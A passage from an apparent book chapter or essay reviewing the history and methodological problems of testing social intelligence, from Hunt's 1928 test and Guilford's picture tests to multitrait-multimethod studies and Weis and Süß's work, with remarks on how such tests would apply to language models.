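The evidence gives little support to the idea that people who understand others nearly always treat them well, so researchers probably can't measure understanding alone and ignore how people treat others.

Vernon's 1933 paper also reported a study of 48 people, who completed twenty measures of the ability to judge personality. Their results were extremely inconsistent. Accuracy depended on whom they judged, what they judged and under what conditions. People who were good at judging themselves tended to be more intelligent than average and to have a better sense of humour. Good judges of friends were less sociable than good self-judges. Good judges of strangers were more intelligent and artistic than average and, under certain conditions, more asocial.

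That last result is awkward for Vernon's definition, which combines insight into strangers with ease in society. If people who are strong in one tend to be weak in the other, a total score will be hard to interpret. A shy person with 9 points for insight and 3 for ease would get the same total as a cheerful, unobservant person with 3 and 9. But the result is only suggestive, because Vernon compared many measures, and with 48 people, two unrelated measures will correlate more strongly than about 0.28 in either direction one time in twenty.

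In a 1990 study that Weis and Süß describe, Stricker and Rock tested understanding and behaviour more directly. Participants watched video scenes of an interview between a subordinate and a superior. In one part, they replied aloud as the superior, and judges marked the replies for effectiveness and originality. In another, they wrote a description of the situation, which was marked for accuracy. The study also included a measure of nonverbal social skills. Correlations among its performance measures of social intelligence ranged from −0.08 to 0.37. The written descriptions correlated at 0.30 with a verbal measure of academic intelligence.

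Understanding and acting may be different abilities, but this study cannot establish that by itself. Participants wrote their descriptions and spoke their replies, so the difference in method may explain some of the disagreement.

In a 1983 study by Ford and Tisak, judges rated how people behaved in an interview, including whether they spoke effectively and responded appropriately to questions. Kang and colleagues report that measures of social intelligence accounted for 18 per cent of the variation in the judges' ratings, slightly more than the 13 per cent for academic tests. The social measures included participants' ratings of their own social skills and ratings by others. Such ratings could help predict behaviour in the interview because they recorded how people usually behave, whether or not those people understood others well.

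### Why convenient tests are hard to devise

Thorndike warned in 1920 that convenient tests of social intelligence would be hard to devise. He wrote that people show plenty of it in nurseries, factories and salesrooms, but not under the standardised conditions of a laboratory. To show it, people need other people to respond to, time to adapt their responses, and face, voice and gesture to work with.

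For decades, most researchers did what was convenient. Landy's *History, Her Story* describes research from 1920 to the early 1960s as largely a mindless search for anything that correlated with one popular test. Some later studies came closer to what Thorndike had in mind. In 1984, for instance, Frederiksen, Carlson and Ward had participants play a doctor interviewing a patient. According to Weis and Süß, interview performance had only a few substantial correlations with academic intelligence, and some of those were negative.

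Weis and Süß also object that written tests present the details of a situation one after another, whereas a person walking into a tense meeting takes in faces, voices and seating more or less at once. Schneider, Ackerman and Kanfer argued in 1996 that social tasks overlap more with academic ability when the material is new to people, contradicts their expectations or is highly structured. Drawing on this work, Weis and Süß believe that written tests of social intelligence tend to have all three features, so people solve them much as they would an academic test.

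These objections apply unevenly to a text-only chatbot. A twenty-message conversation with a real person gives it someone to respond to and time to adapt, which a multiple-choice benchmark does not. But no text-only test can supply face, voice and gesture, which Thorndike thought of as tools as well as clues. A foreman can soften a correction with a smile, while a chatbot has only words. If a user repeats a colleague's remark without conveying its tone, the chatbot misses the tone, although it can ask how the colleague said it.

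How much this matters depends on the system's job. A written test is a poor imitation of people's social lives because they don't usually interact only in writing. A text chatbot does, so a written conversation is a fair sample of its work. Good results in that test would not show that the same model could run a robot in a care home, where residents may show distress by turning away or falling silent.

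Text also makes it harder to separate social skill from skill with language. Every social question put to a text-only system also tests reading, so a wrong answer could come from poor social skill or poor reading. Psychologists had some success in separating social from academic intelligence by using photographs, as Barnes and Sternberg did with pictures of couples and supervisors. Researchers can do the same with a model that accepts images.

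## Hunt's test of 1928 and its overlap with IQ

By 1927, seven years after Edward Thorndike's article, Fred Moss and Thelma Hunt, psychologists at George Washington University, had shortened his definition to "the ability to get along with others". That year they analysed the scores of 7,000 people on the George Washington Social Intelligence Test in *Are You Socially Intelligent?*, an article for Scientific American. Hunt published an academic paper on the test in 1928, which language researchers still cite.

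The test was in use before 1928. The Harvard Crimson (1925), Harvard's student newspaper, reported that Moss had just given it to 1,200 students, after trying it in several thousand cases of police selection. He hoped to identify which students were good mixers and would get on in the world. Moss and Hunt probably used pencil and paper because they had thousands of people to test, and one examiner could give a written test to a full lecture hall.

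Because the new definition covers only behaviour, a researcher could check it by asking the people around somebody whether they get along with that person, but Hunt's test did not do this. Reardon (1975), in *An Exploration of the Relationship between Social Intelligence and Students' Fields of Study*, points out that Hunt defined an ability to deal with people, but a written test with no measure of social effectiveness could at best measure how well somebody understands them.

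### What the test contained

Reardon lists six sections in the original test. Weis and Süß describe the five sections of a shorter version that Moss, Hunt and two colleagues published in 1955.

| Section | Task | Original | 1955 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement in social situations | Choose the best answer to a social problem | Yes | Yes |
| Memory for names and faces | Study some photographs, then pick them out of a larger group | Yes | Yes |
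| Observation of human behaviour | Mark statements about people true or false | Yes | Yes |
| Mental states behind words | Choose which of four mental states a remark expresses | Yes | Yes |
| Mental states from facial expression | Judge somebody's state of mind from their face | Yes | No |
| Social information | Answer questions about social matters | Yes | No |
| Sense of humour | Choose the best ending for a joke | No | Yes |

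The Crimson printed a question of the first kind. A Harvard graduate works as the caretaker of a small playground, and the student has to underline whether the graduate is most likely a drunkard or drug addict, unusually fond of children, unable to adjust to a position of responsibility, or "a moron". The newspaper remarked that Moss seemed to have a low opinion of Harvard graduates, but did not say which answer he counted as correct.

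Establishing the right answer would probably require a survey of Harvard graduates who look after playgrounds, but a student can still guess what the examiner wants. Somebody who knows that a Harvard degree normally leads to a better-paid job will see that the question presents the caretaker's job as a failure to be explained, and will probably choose the third answer. Somebody who thinks well of caretakers may choose the second. Neither student has to deal with a caretaker to answer the question. Weis and Süß have a similar objection to the later version, because they think people's scores on it depend less on socially intelligent behaviour than on understanding what matters in a particular social milieu.

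The section on mental states behind words is closer to the problem of the manager's "interesting". An invented example might be the remark "I had hoped you would at least telephone", with disappointment, pride, fear and envy as the choices. Almost any adult who reads English would get this right. To separate good candidates from average ones, a test writer needs harder questions, and the easiest way to write them is to offer choices that are closer in meaning, such as chagrin, remorse, resentment and contempt. A person who understands the speaker perfectly can then lose the mark by not knowing what "chagrin" means.

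The 1955 version also dropped the only section in which people judged a state of mind from a face. Photographs remained only in the memory section, and a person can recognise a face without knowing what its owner is feeling.

### Hunt's evidence that it worked

To show that the test measured something social, Hunt compared scores with signs of social success outside the test. Kihlstrom and Cantor list three: adults' occupational status, the number of extracurricular activities college students took part in, and supervisors' ratings of how well employees got along with people.

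Occupational status is the weakest of these, because academic ability also helps people into high-status jobs. Suppose an IQ test correlates at 0.40 with occupational status and at 0.54 with a social test. Even if the social test has no other connection with status, we should expect it to correlate with status at about 0.54 × 0.40 = 0.22. A researcher who looked only at that 0.22 might take it as evidence of social skill.

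The number of extracurricular activities students take part in reflects how sociable they are, but also how much free time they have. Students who work every evening will join few clubs, and a student can join several even if everybody finds them tiresome.

Supervisors' ratings come much closer to the definition, but a supervisor mainly sees how employees treat supervisors, and may rate competent workers generously on everything. A researcher could rule this out by checking whether, among employees of equal academic ability, those with higher social scores still got better ratings. Later evidence on similar tests is discouraging. Weis and Süß report that in Keating's 1978 study, the verbal social tests were no better than the academic tests at predicting how effective people seemed to their peers.

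### What a correlation of 0.54 means

Hunt's own data also contained the main evidence against the test. Total scores on Hunt's test correlated at 0.54 with scores on a mental alertness test, an early kind of IQ test.

Variance measures how much scores differ from person to person. Squaring the correlation between two tests gives the proportion of the variance in one test's scores that a straight-line prediction from the other's accounts for. Here, 0.54 squared is about 0.29, so each test accounts for about 29 per cent of the variance in the other and leaves about 71 per cent unexplained.

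This connection is loose for individuals. If somebody's alertness score is one standard deviation above average, the best guess for their social score is 0.54 standard deviations above average, but that guess will often be badly wrong. The typical error is 84 per cent as large as it would be if we guessed the average for everybody. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, about 68 of every 100 people who are above average in alertness will also be above average on the social test, compared with 50 if the tests were unrelated.

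Some of the remaining 71 per cent of the differences in social scores comes from luck, tiredness and careless reading rather than social ability. These influences would change if the same people took the test again. A test's reliability measures its consistency, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for perfect consistency. Noise in either test pulls the correlation between them towards zero. To estimate the correlation without noise, psychologists divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If both tests had a reliability of 0.8, for example, the corrected correlation would be 0.54 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.68, and the shared variance would rise from 29 to 46 per cent.

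The figure also doesn't show why the scores overlap. Nightingale (1973), in *Social Intelligence: Fact or Artifact?*, gives three possible explanations for a correlation between a written social test and a written test of abstract intelligence. The tests may measure the same ability, one or both may fail to measure the intended ability well, or the overlap may come from the format, since both require people to get meaning from words.

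Some overlap with IQ is reasonable, because working out what a manager meant takes reasoning, and people who reason well should have some advantage at it. A correlation of 0.54 with an IQ test would be tolerable if the social test correlated still more strongly with other measures of social intelligence. Weis and Süß report no evidence that it did, and they give correlations with verbal intelligence of up to 0.70, or 49 per cent shared variance. Together, these findings are much more damaging than Hunt's 0.54 alone.

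Other written tests also overlapped with IQ. In 1967, Bottrill reported a correlation of 0.61 between verbal IQ and a paper-and-pencil test of social intelligence among college students. Reardon describes the test as Bottrill's own, while Nightingale takes it to be Moss's.

### The search for a social factor

Robert Thorndike, Edward's son, published *Factor Analysis of Social and Abstract Intelligence* (1936) while at George Washington University. Hunt's correlation of 0.54 used a total score, so it couldn't show whether the sections of the test had something in common beyond what they shared with IQ tests. Factor analysis can test this. If they did, the analysis should produce a social factor alongside the verbal one.

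According to Reardon, Hunt's social intelligence test had high weights on a verbal factor, and Robert Thorndike could not identify any factor as social intelligence. Woodrow got the same result in 1939.

These two analyses are good evidence that the test failed, but weaker evidence that social intelligence doesn't exist. Factor analysis can only find an ability that affects scores on several of the tests in the data. Ten arithmetic tests would reveal no musical factor, even though musical ability exists. Similarly, a section on joke endings and another on true-or-false statements may have measured too little of whatever makes people easy to get along with.

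In 1937, Robert Thorndike and Stein reviewed attempts to measure social intelligence and drew a conclusion of this more limited kind. They noted that the Moss test correlated strongly with abstract intelligence and, in a passage Nightingale quotes, doubted "whether any test which is predominately verbal can measure social ability". They were objecting to the use of mostly verbal tests, so someone could accept their objection and still look for a better way to measure social ability.

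A social test that uses pictures instead of words can still overlap with nonsocial abilities. Nightingale tried to separate social ability from test format by giving 60 undergraduates four tests: a social one in words, a social one in pictures, a set of verbal analogies, and a set of abstract visual patterns to complete. The two social tests correlated at 0.38. The social test in words correlated at only 0.21 with the verbal analogies, as one would hope, but the social test in pictures correlated at 0.45 with the abstract patterns, slightly more than with the other social test.

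The results do not fully support Nightingale's conclusion that this part of social intelligence was distinct from analytic ability and that the format could not explain the distinction. Under Campbell and Fiske's rules, the two social tests should correlate more with each other than either does with a non-social test in the same format, and the picture test fails this requirement. The study does not establish the reverse either, because the gap between 0.38 and 0.45 is small enough to be due to chance in a group of 60.

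### Wechsler's conclusion and the reply to it

David Wechsler, who devised some of the most widely used IQ tests, went further than Robert Thorndike and Stein. He concluded that social intelligence is general intelligence applied to social situations. On this view, somebody who works out that a manager disliked a talk is using the same ability as somebody who solves a puzzle, and psychologists need no separate test for it. Wechsler did not deny that people differ in social skill. *Social Intelligence: A Preliminary Investigation of Its Development in Children* (Dydyk, 1973) quotes his 1958 description of social intelligence as "a facility in dealing with human beings". According to Landy, most serious specialists in mental testing, including Wechsler, Cronbach and Robert Thorndike, had dismissed the idea of social intelligence by 1960.

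Shanley, Walker and Foley replied in 1971 that the correlations between social and academic tests were too weak to prove Wechsler right. If social intelligence were only general intelligence, a good test of one should predict scores on a good test of the other almost perfectly, apart from noise, and a correlation of 0.54 is far below that.

Shanley and colleagues' own results weaken their reply. They gave pupils in the sixth, ninth and twelfth grades a newer set of tests instead of Hunt's, made up mostly of pictures and devised by the psychologist J. P. Guilford's research group. Reardon reports that correlations with verbal intelligence reached 0.67 among the ninth-graders, and that Shanley and colleagues questioned whether the tests were independent of verbal IQ. A correlation of 0.67 means 45 per cent shared variance before any correction for measurement error.

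Shanley and colleagues were right about the logic. But a modest correlation doesn't refute Wechsler either, because a social test can differ from an IQ test for reasons unrelated to social ability. Hunt's test included memory for photographs of faces, so people with a poor memory for faces would lose marks. That would lower the correlation with IQ without making the test any more social.

To settle the question, researchers would need two quite different measures of social intelligence that still correlate after controlling for general intelligence. If good measures repeatedly failed to do so, Wechsler's view would look much stronger. Hunt's test can't serve as one of the two measures because nobody has shown that it measures social intelligence. In their later chapter in *The Cambridge Handbook of Intelligence*, Kihlstrom and Cantor still ask whether social intelligence is a different form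 of intelligence or general intelligence applied to social situations.

### Giving such a test to a language model

A written test of social intelligence that mostly measures verbal ability is even less informative about a language model than about a person, because models acquire so much of their ability from text.

People who take a test like Hunt's have usually spent their whole lives among other people. If those who choose better answers also tend to behave better at work, an employer can use the answers as a rough guide to behaviour, even though the test involves no social interaction. The supervisors' ratings were meant to support this use of the test, but they support it only for people. A language model produces its answers in a different way, so a researcher can't assume that good answers go with good behaviour in a model just because they do in policemen or students.

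Several of the sections would also be easier for a model than for a person, for reasons unrelated to social skill. A computer can store photographs of faces exactly. Choosing the best ending for a joke resembles predicting how a text continues, which language models are first trained to do. A model that has read enough American writing could also work out what a psychologist in 1925 would assume about a Harvard graduate who looked after a playground, even if it were bad at talking to him.

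Researchers can test for this problem by giving models a second written test that matches the social one in length, vocabulary and number of options but has no social content, and then having people rate how the same models behave in conversation. Suppose that, across many models, the two written tests correlate at 0.70, and the non-social test correlates at 0.60 with the conversation ratings. By the same calculation as for occupational status, we would expect verbal ability alone to produce a correlation of 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42 between the social test and the ratings. The social test would add very little if the observed correlation were 0.50, even though that figure would seem respectable on its own. If it were 0.80, the researchers would have good reason to think that the social questions measured something the other questions missed.

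## Guilford's thirty abilities and the search for a common factor

The American psychologist J. P. Guilford still pursued social intelligence after Hunt's test failed. He ran a large research project on human aptitudes at the University of Southern California, and his general theory of intelligence implied that social intelligence was thirty separate abilities, each needing its own tests.

### The thirty abilities

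The 1967 version of Guilford's model describes every intellectual ability by three features. The operation is what the mind does with information, the content is the kind of information, and the product is the form of the result.

| Feature | Possibilities |
|---|---|
| Operation | Cognition (understanding), memory, divergent production (thinking of many answers), convergent production (finding the one answer that fits), evaluation |
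| Content | Figural (shapes), symbolic (letters and numbers), semantic (meanings of words), behavioural (what people do and what it reveals about them) |
| Product | Units, classes, relations, systems, transformations, implications |

Each combination of one operation, one content and one product is an ability, so there are 5 × 4 × 6 = 120. Of these, 5 × 6 = 30 have behavioural content and make up social intelligence. For example, recognising what one face expresses is cognition of a behavioural unit, and working out how two people are related is cognition of a behavioural relation. *Social Intelligence and Nonverbal Communication* gives a total of 150 for a later version of the model, which has five kinds of content.

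Chan (1968), in *Cognitive Behavioural Products of the Structure of Intellect Model*, explains that Guilford added the behavioural category in 1958 on purely hypothetical grounds, to make room for what Thorndike and others had written about social intelligence. Factor analyses had often found pairs of similar abilities, one for words and one for figures, and Guilford expected the pattern to extend to behaviour. His guess was reasonable, but how people handle words and figures is weak evidence of how they understand one another.

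In principle, the thirty abilities include both halves of Thorndike's definition. According to Chan, cognition covers understanding people, while divergent and convergent production cover the "doing" side. But Guilford's group built tests only for cognition and divergent production, which account for twelve of the thirty abilities. In 1969 Hendricks, Guilford and Hoepfner described productive abilities such as keeping up a sequence of interactions with another person. Weis and Süß know of no later research that took these tests much further.

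### The picture tests

Tests that used words had failed, so Maureen O'Sullivan and Richard de Mille, who worked for Guilford, used as few words as possible in their own tests. In a reply printed with Landy's article, O'Sullivan recalls that they made 23 tests out of photographs, cartoons, drawings and sounds during a five-year project.

The group often started from an existing test and replaced its content. In a vocabulary test, people may have to choose which of several words means about the same as a given word. In the equivalent test, Faces, they see a woman's face and choose which of four men's faces expresses the same feeling. In Expression Grouping, they see three faces with something in common and choose a fourth that belongs with them. In Picture Exchange, a sequence of photographs tells a story, and people have to replace one photograph so that the story has a different meaning.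 Of the tests the group eventually published, only Social Translations was in words. It is about remarks whose meaning changes with the speakers.

In 1965, O'Sullivan, Guilford and de Mille reported on 240 eleventh-grade pupils who took tests of understanding behaviour and tests of nonsocial abilities. Using factor analysis, they found six factors for understanding behaviour, one for each of Guilford's six products.

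The individual tests were rather weak measures of these factors. Of the tests that O'Sullivan and colleagues recommended, Expression Grouping had the highest weight listed by Chan, 0.59. Squaring this shows that the factor accounted for about 35 per cent of the differences in scores on that test. For Faces, with a weight of 0.40, the share was only 16 per cent. Reliabilities ranged from 0.29 to 0.86 and were sometimes lower in other samples. Weis (2008), in *Theory and Measurement of Social Intelligence as a Cognitive Performance Construct*, lists a reliability of 0.62 for Expression Grouping in the original study and 0.20 in a 2003 study by Barchard.

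Chan gave six of the tests to 182 eighth-graders. They averaged 14.5 points on Social Translations, compared with 17.5 for the eleventh-graders in the original study, and the gap was similar on the other five tests. Chan took this as a sign that the tests measure some intellectual ability, but that ability need not be social, since vocabulary also grows with age. Chan found evidence of a social dimension among the eighth-graders, though it was less distinct than among the older pupils.

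Caution is also needed because the same correlations can support quite different sets of factors. The four invented tests used earlier to explain factor analysis came from a social factor and a verbal factor. A researcher could replace these with two new factors that fit the correlations equally well. A test's weight on the first would be the sum of its social and verbal weights, divided by √2. Its weight on the second would be its social weight minus its verbal weight, divided by √2.

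| Test | Social | Verbal | First new factor | Second new factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Photographs | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Written questions | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.71 | −0.42 |
| Vocabulary | 0 | 0.9 | 0.64 | −0.64 |

The new weights imply exactly the same correlations. For role-play and photographs, the old weights give (0.8 × 0.7) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.57, and the new ones give (0.64 × 0.57) + (0.49 × 0.42), which is also 0.57. But all four tests now have large weights on the first factor, which a researcher could easily call general intelligence.

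Psychologists call this step rotation. Guilford's group preferred rotations that kept the factors uncorrelated, which makes abilities look more separate than they may be. Chan rotated factors by hand to try to reproduce the structure Guilford's theory predicted. Because researchers have so much freedom in choosing a rotation, a match between the factors and the theory is weaker evidence than it seems.

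In 1999 Romney and Pyryt reanalysed Guilford's social tests and found one factor instead of six. This is evidence against the theory of separate abilities, but it doesn't establish what the one factor is. It could be an ability to understand people, or merely an ability to solve multiple-choice puzzles.

A 1991 study by Riggio, Messamer and Throckmorton gives some support to the less flattering answer. They gave people four of the tests and a vocabulary test, and all five had substantial weights on the same factor. According to Weis, the three picture tests had correlations of 0.19 to 0.45 with verbal ability, while Social Translations had correlations of 0.43 to 0.52. Using pictures therefore reduced the overlap with verbal ability but did not remove it.

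O'Sullivan left the project around the time it was gaining acceptance. In 1970 Cronbach judged that at least one of the factors was clearly distinct. In the reply printed with Landy's article, O'Sullivan explains that other parts of life needed attention, and that computer programs of the period could handle only about thirty variables at a time. Good photographs and video were also very expensive.

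### How the answer depends on the method

Other psychologists asked whether social intelligence is separate from academic intelligence. Their answers depended heavily on how they measured it.

Keating's 1978 study used written tests. In one of them, the Chapin Social Insight Test, test-takers read about a social problem and give the most logical or intelligent solution or explanation. Keating found no coherent set of factors and concluded that the "putative domain of social intelligence lacks empirical coherency" (quoted in Kang and colleagues). IQ tests also require the most logical answer, so some overlap with them was to be expected.

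Scores on Barnes and Sternberg's photographs of couples and supervisors did not correlate significantly with academic intelligence. This result seems much better, but the details Weis gives weaken it. The study had only 40 participants, so a correlation had to exceed about 0.31 to be significant. The couples test also had a reliability of only 0.34, so even if it measured exactly the same ability as an academic test with a reliability of 0.9, we would expect the two to correlate at only √(0.34 × 0.9), or about 0.55.

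The couples test had correlations of 0.08 to 0.14 with the academic tests, and of only 0.14 with the supervisor test, which was supposed to measure the same skill. If the low correlations with the academic tests prove that the couples test measures something other than academic ability, then its low correlation with the supervisor test is reason to doubt that the two photograph tests measure the same thing.

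Studies of observed behaviour have generally separated social from academic intelligence. In Ford and Tisak's interviews, the social measures correlated more strongly with one another than with academic tests and formed a factor of their own. Kang and colleagues point out that the two factors may partly reflect a difference in method, because Ford and Tisak measured academic intelligence with tests that have right and wrong answers but relied on ratings for much of social intelligence.

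Frederiksen and colleagues also separated the two, using simulated medical interviews. But the negative correlations trouble Weis and Süß, who think any kind of intelligence should correlate at least slightly with academic intelligence. Weis and Süß also note that both studies used only interviews, which are a small part of social life.

Questionnaires separate social intelligence from academic intelligence most clearly. In 1986 Marlowe asked people about their own social abilities and found that their answers had almost no correlation with their scores on academic tests. Marlowe had expected four dimensions of social intelligence, but the analysis gave five: concern for others, social skills, empathy, emotionality and social anxiety. It is odd to count anxiety as part of an intelligence, and Marlowe had no independent evidence that the questionnaire measured ability.

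Researchers still rely on questionnaires. *Quantifying social performance* (Wild, Cutler and Bachorowski, 2023) identifies the Tromsø Social Intelligence Scale, published by Silvera and colleagues in 2001, as the most commonly used measure of social intelligence. It asks people how well they understand others and handle social situations. Wild and colleagues object that such scales mix social intelligence with social skills and confidence in those skills. A tactless person who has never noticed how his remarks affect others could score very highly. In Riggio and colleagues' 1991 study, self-reported social skills correlated at only 0.09 to 0.19 with Guilford's tests.

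| Method | Study | Separate from academic intelligence? | Do the social measures agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written tests | Keating, 1978 | No | No |
| Photographs | Barnes and Sternberg, 1989 | Apparently, but with a very unreliable test | With self-reports, but hardly with each other |
| Observed behaviour | Ford and Tisak, 1983 | Yes | Yes, but many were ratings |
| Observed behaviour | Frederiksen and colleagues, 1984 | Mostly | Not convincingly shown |
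| Self-report | Marlowe, 1986 | Yes | Not shown |

Measures of social intelligence tend to overlap with IQ tests only when they resemble those tests, so a researcher's choice of method can determine whether social intelligence appears distinct from what IQ tests measure.

### Separating abilities from methods

Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod design deals with this problem by measuring at least two abilities with at least two methods each. If the tests are good, measures of the same ability by different methods should correlate more strongly than measures of different abilities by the same method.

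Suppose a researcher measures social perception and academic intelligence, each with a test in words and a test in pictures, and the two abilities correlate at 0.3. Each test score is 0.6 times the relevant ability, plus 0.6 times skill with the test's format, plus a remainder specific to the test. The format skills are unrelated to each other and to the abilities.

Two tests of the same ability in different formats then correlate at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Two tests of different abilities in different formats correlate at 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.3, or about 0.11. If the abilities differ but the format is the same, the shared format adds 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, for a correlation of about 0.47.

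| | Social, words | Social, pictures | Academic, words | Academic, pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social, words | 1 | | | |
| Social, pictures | 0.36 | 1 | | |
| Academic, words | 0.47 | 0.11 | 1 | |
| Academic, pictures | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 1 |

A researcher who tested both social perception and academic intelligence in words would find a correlation of 0.47 and might conclude that the two abilities overlap a good deal. Testing social perception in pictures instead would give a correlation of 0.11, which might suggest that they have almost nothing in common. The true figure is 0.3. The whole table shows that tests in the same format correlate more strongly than tests of the same ability, a warning that the format affects the scores too much.

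Since the 1990s, psychologists have usually used confirmatory factor analysis to estimate the weights of the abilities and the methods. They can then estimate how strongly the abilities correlate after removing the influence of the methods. Four tests are too few for these calculations, so real studies use more abilities, more methods or both.

Wong, Day, Maxwell and Meara did this in the first of two studies they published in 1995. As Weis and Süß describe it, they measured academic intelligence, social perception and effective behaviour towards the opposite sex. To measure behaviour, they filmed a man and a woman meeting for the first time and had raters score what each person said and did. To measure social perception, they used the George Washington test's section on the mental states behind words, along with Guilford's Expression Grouping. They also collected self-reports and reports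 by other people.

The best model had three correlated abilities and four uncorrelated methods (verbal, nonverbal, self-report and other-report). After the researchers had allowed for the methods, social perception correlated at 0.67 with academic intelligence (45 per cent shared variance) and at 0.54 with social behaviour (29 per cent). Social perception was therefore more strongly correlated with academic intelligence than with the social behaviour it was supposed to help explain.

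The gap between 0.67 and 0.54 could be due to chance, because the study had only 134 participants. Weis reports that the two tests of social perception correlated at only 0.06, so the social perception factor can't represent much that they share. Weis and Süß make a related criticism of this whole group of studies, in which tests and people's reports had strikingly different weights on the same ability.

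The 0.67 does not mean that social perception is just academic intelligence. Kang and colleagues, two of whom worked on the study, looked at three models from this line of research that merged all the social and academic abilities into one, and none fitted the data. They consider this some of the strongest evidence that the two kinds of intelligence are distinct.

Related studies suggest that the distinction is clearer for some social abilities than for others. In 1997 Jones and Day showed people short videos of ambiguous social situations and asked them to list every possible interpretation. They could separate this skill, which they called social cognitive flexibility, from academic problem solving, but they could not separate social knowledge, which they measured with Expression Grouping and Social Translations. Wong and colleagues could separate social knowledge in their second study,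 but they measured it differently, by asking people to choose solutions to social problems and to spot mistakes of etiquette in drawings.

In 2000, Lee and colleagues found almost too much separation between social and academic intelligence. In one of their models, the general factors for the two correlated at 0.37, but a simpler model with no correlation between them fitted about as well. Kang and colleagues note that by some standards an ability that doesn't correlate with other kinds of intelligence is not an intelligence. Researchers who want to establish social intelligence therefore have to find a correlation with IQ that is clearly above zero but not so high that the new test is redundant.

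### Weis and Süß's five abilities

Each of these studies covered its own small set of abilities, so their results are hard to combine. One way to draw up a common list is to ask ordinary people what they mean by social intelligence, as Kosmitzki and John did in 1993. According to Kang and colleagues, the components they identified were understanding people, dealing well with them, being warm and caring, being open to new experiences and ideas, taking other people's perspectives, knowing social rules and norms, and adapting socially. The swindler who befriended a widower to get at his savings would do well on most of these, but not on being warm and caring, which describes character more than ability.

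Weis and Süß instead propose five abilities, drawn from earlier definitions and tests and limited to those involved in understanding and thinking.

| Ability | What it involves | Example of a task |
|---|---|---|
| Social understanding | Interpreting what people express and what it implies in the situation | Judge how two people in a video are related |
| Social memory | Deliberately storing and recalling information about people | Recall names and faces |
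| Social perception | Noticing social information quickly | Press a key as soon as two people make eye contact |
| Social creativity | Thinking of many different interpretations or solutions | List everything an ambiguous scene could mean |
| Social knowledge | Practical know-how that people cannot easily teach or put into words | Rate possible ways of handling a problem at work |

Social knowledge may affect performance on the other four components of the model. It also depends on culture, so no test of it could suit everybody. A later study derived six competencies from this model.

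Weis and Süß treat social behaviour as a result of the five abilities, not as one of them. It also depends on the person's mood, aims, values and personality, and on the demands of the situation. This makes the abilities easier to test and explains why someone with excellent understanding may still behave badly. But it leaves out the second half of Thorndike's definition, so a swindler could get full marks on all five abilities.

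In 2004 Weis and Süß tested three of the abilities: understanding, memory and knowledge. They used words, pictures and videos, and controlled for verbal material. The results fitted a model with three separate factors that correlated at 0.42 to 0.50. The factors were separable from academic intelligence. Self-reported social skills did not agree with the test results and mostly reflected personality traits such as extraversion.

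Support for the individual factors was uneven. All the scores for social knowledge came from one written questionnaire for managers. Weis lists the correlations between tests that the two researchers reported in 2007, based on 118 people. Social Translations, a written test of understanding, correlated more strongly with the managers' questionnaire, which was meant to measure knowledge (0.36), than with another written test of understanding (0.22) or a video test of understanding (0.09). Again, a shared format seems to have mattered at least as much as a shared ability.

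Weis then helped develop a new set of tests that used recordings of real people instead of actors and invented cases. In the final version, test-takers follow eight people, one at a time, through texts, speech, pictures and videos. They judge what each person was feeling and thinking in a scene and how that person related to the others present. They score well if their ratings are close to the person's own. Other tests measured social memory and the speed of social perception.

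Weis used the tests in two studies, the first with 126 university students and the second with a more varied group of adults. The main results were as follows:

| Correlation between | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Social understanding and social memory | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Social understanding and academic reasoning | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Social memory and academic memory | 0.42 | 0.67 |

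These results are the best support so far for the view that understanding people differs from general intelligence. If Wechsler were right that social intelligence is general intelligence applied to social situations, people who reason well should have been clearly better at judging what others felt and thought. The tests of understanding had reliabilities of 0.75 to 0.85 in the second study, so random error cannot explain the low correlation in the way it might for Barnes and Sternberg's photographs. Social memory looks much less distinctive, since people who remember social facts well tend to remember other things well too.

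The results count against the idea that social intelligence is a single ability. Understanding and memory correlated at only 0.20, and Weis found no support in the second study for a general social factor above them. A researcher could still add the two scores together, but would need a practical reason to do so. Understanding also failed to correlate as expected with a separate measure of sensitivity to nonverbal signals, so the new tests still lack good evidence of convergent validity.

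### Who decides the right answer

Weis scored the tests of understanding against what the people in the recordings said they had felt and thought. Many other tests use group consensus, in which an answer gets more credit the more test-takers choose it. The two methods can produce very different scores.

In an example invented by Weis, a person rates their own feeling as 6 on a seven-point scale, and 20 test-takers guess the rating. Guesses of 5 and 7 are equally close, but four test-takers chose 5 and only one chose 7, so consensus scoring gives 0.20 points for a 5 and 0.05 for a 7. When most of the group misjudges the person, consensus scoring gives the most credit to the common mistake.

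Suppose the manager who called the talk "interesting" meant it sincerely, but nine out of ten people take it as a criticism. Under consensus scoring, the one person who understood the manager would lose marks. Scoring by the manager's own account would give that person credit, provided the manager was honest and remembered correctly. Consensus is still a sensible standard if the question is how colleagues would usually take the remark.

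### Social skill as expertise

Wild and colleagues think psychologists have had so much trouble partly because intelligence is the wrong model. They propose treating social skill as a form of expertise, like skill at chess. In their account, expertise draws on a person's abilities, personality traits, skills and experience, and lets that person take in a familiar kind of situation quickly, accurately and as a whole.

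This view mainly adds the role of experience. People usually get better at dealing with somebody as they get to know them, although their general intelligence stays much the same. Someone who has worked with the manager for ten years may know at once what "interesting" means in the manager's remark, while a cleverer newcomer can only guess. On this view, people keep predicting how others will react and correct their predictions when they turn out wrong, so those with more relevant experience start from better predictions.

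Wild and colleagues also distinguish a person's best performance from their typical one. IQ tests measure best performance, but it is unclear which matters more in social life. Trying harder does not always help, since paying close attention to one's own behaviour can make a conversation go worse.

The evidence for the proposal is still thin. The existing scale for social–emotional expertise has 25 items and asks people to rate themselves, the kind of measure that Wild and colleagues criticise. They do report some outside support for the scale, since observers who did not know the participants rated the social interactions of high scorers more favourably.

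Wild and colleagues don't know whether expertise in one setting carries over to another. An experienced nurse may be very good with frightened patients but awkward at a sales meeting. Researchers could test this by observing the same people with patients, customers, friends and strangers. If those who did well in one setting usually did well in the others, there would be a common factor in social behaviour, whatever its origin. If they didn't, a single score for social intelligence would depend mainly on which settings the test included.

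## Social intelligence as knowledge, not a score

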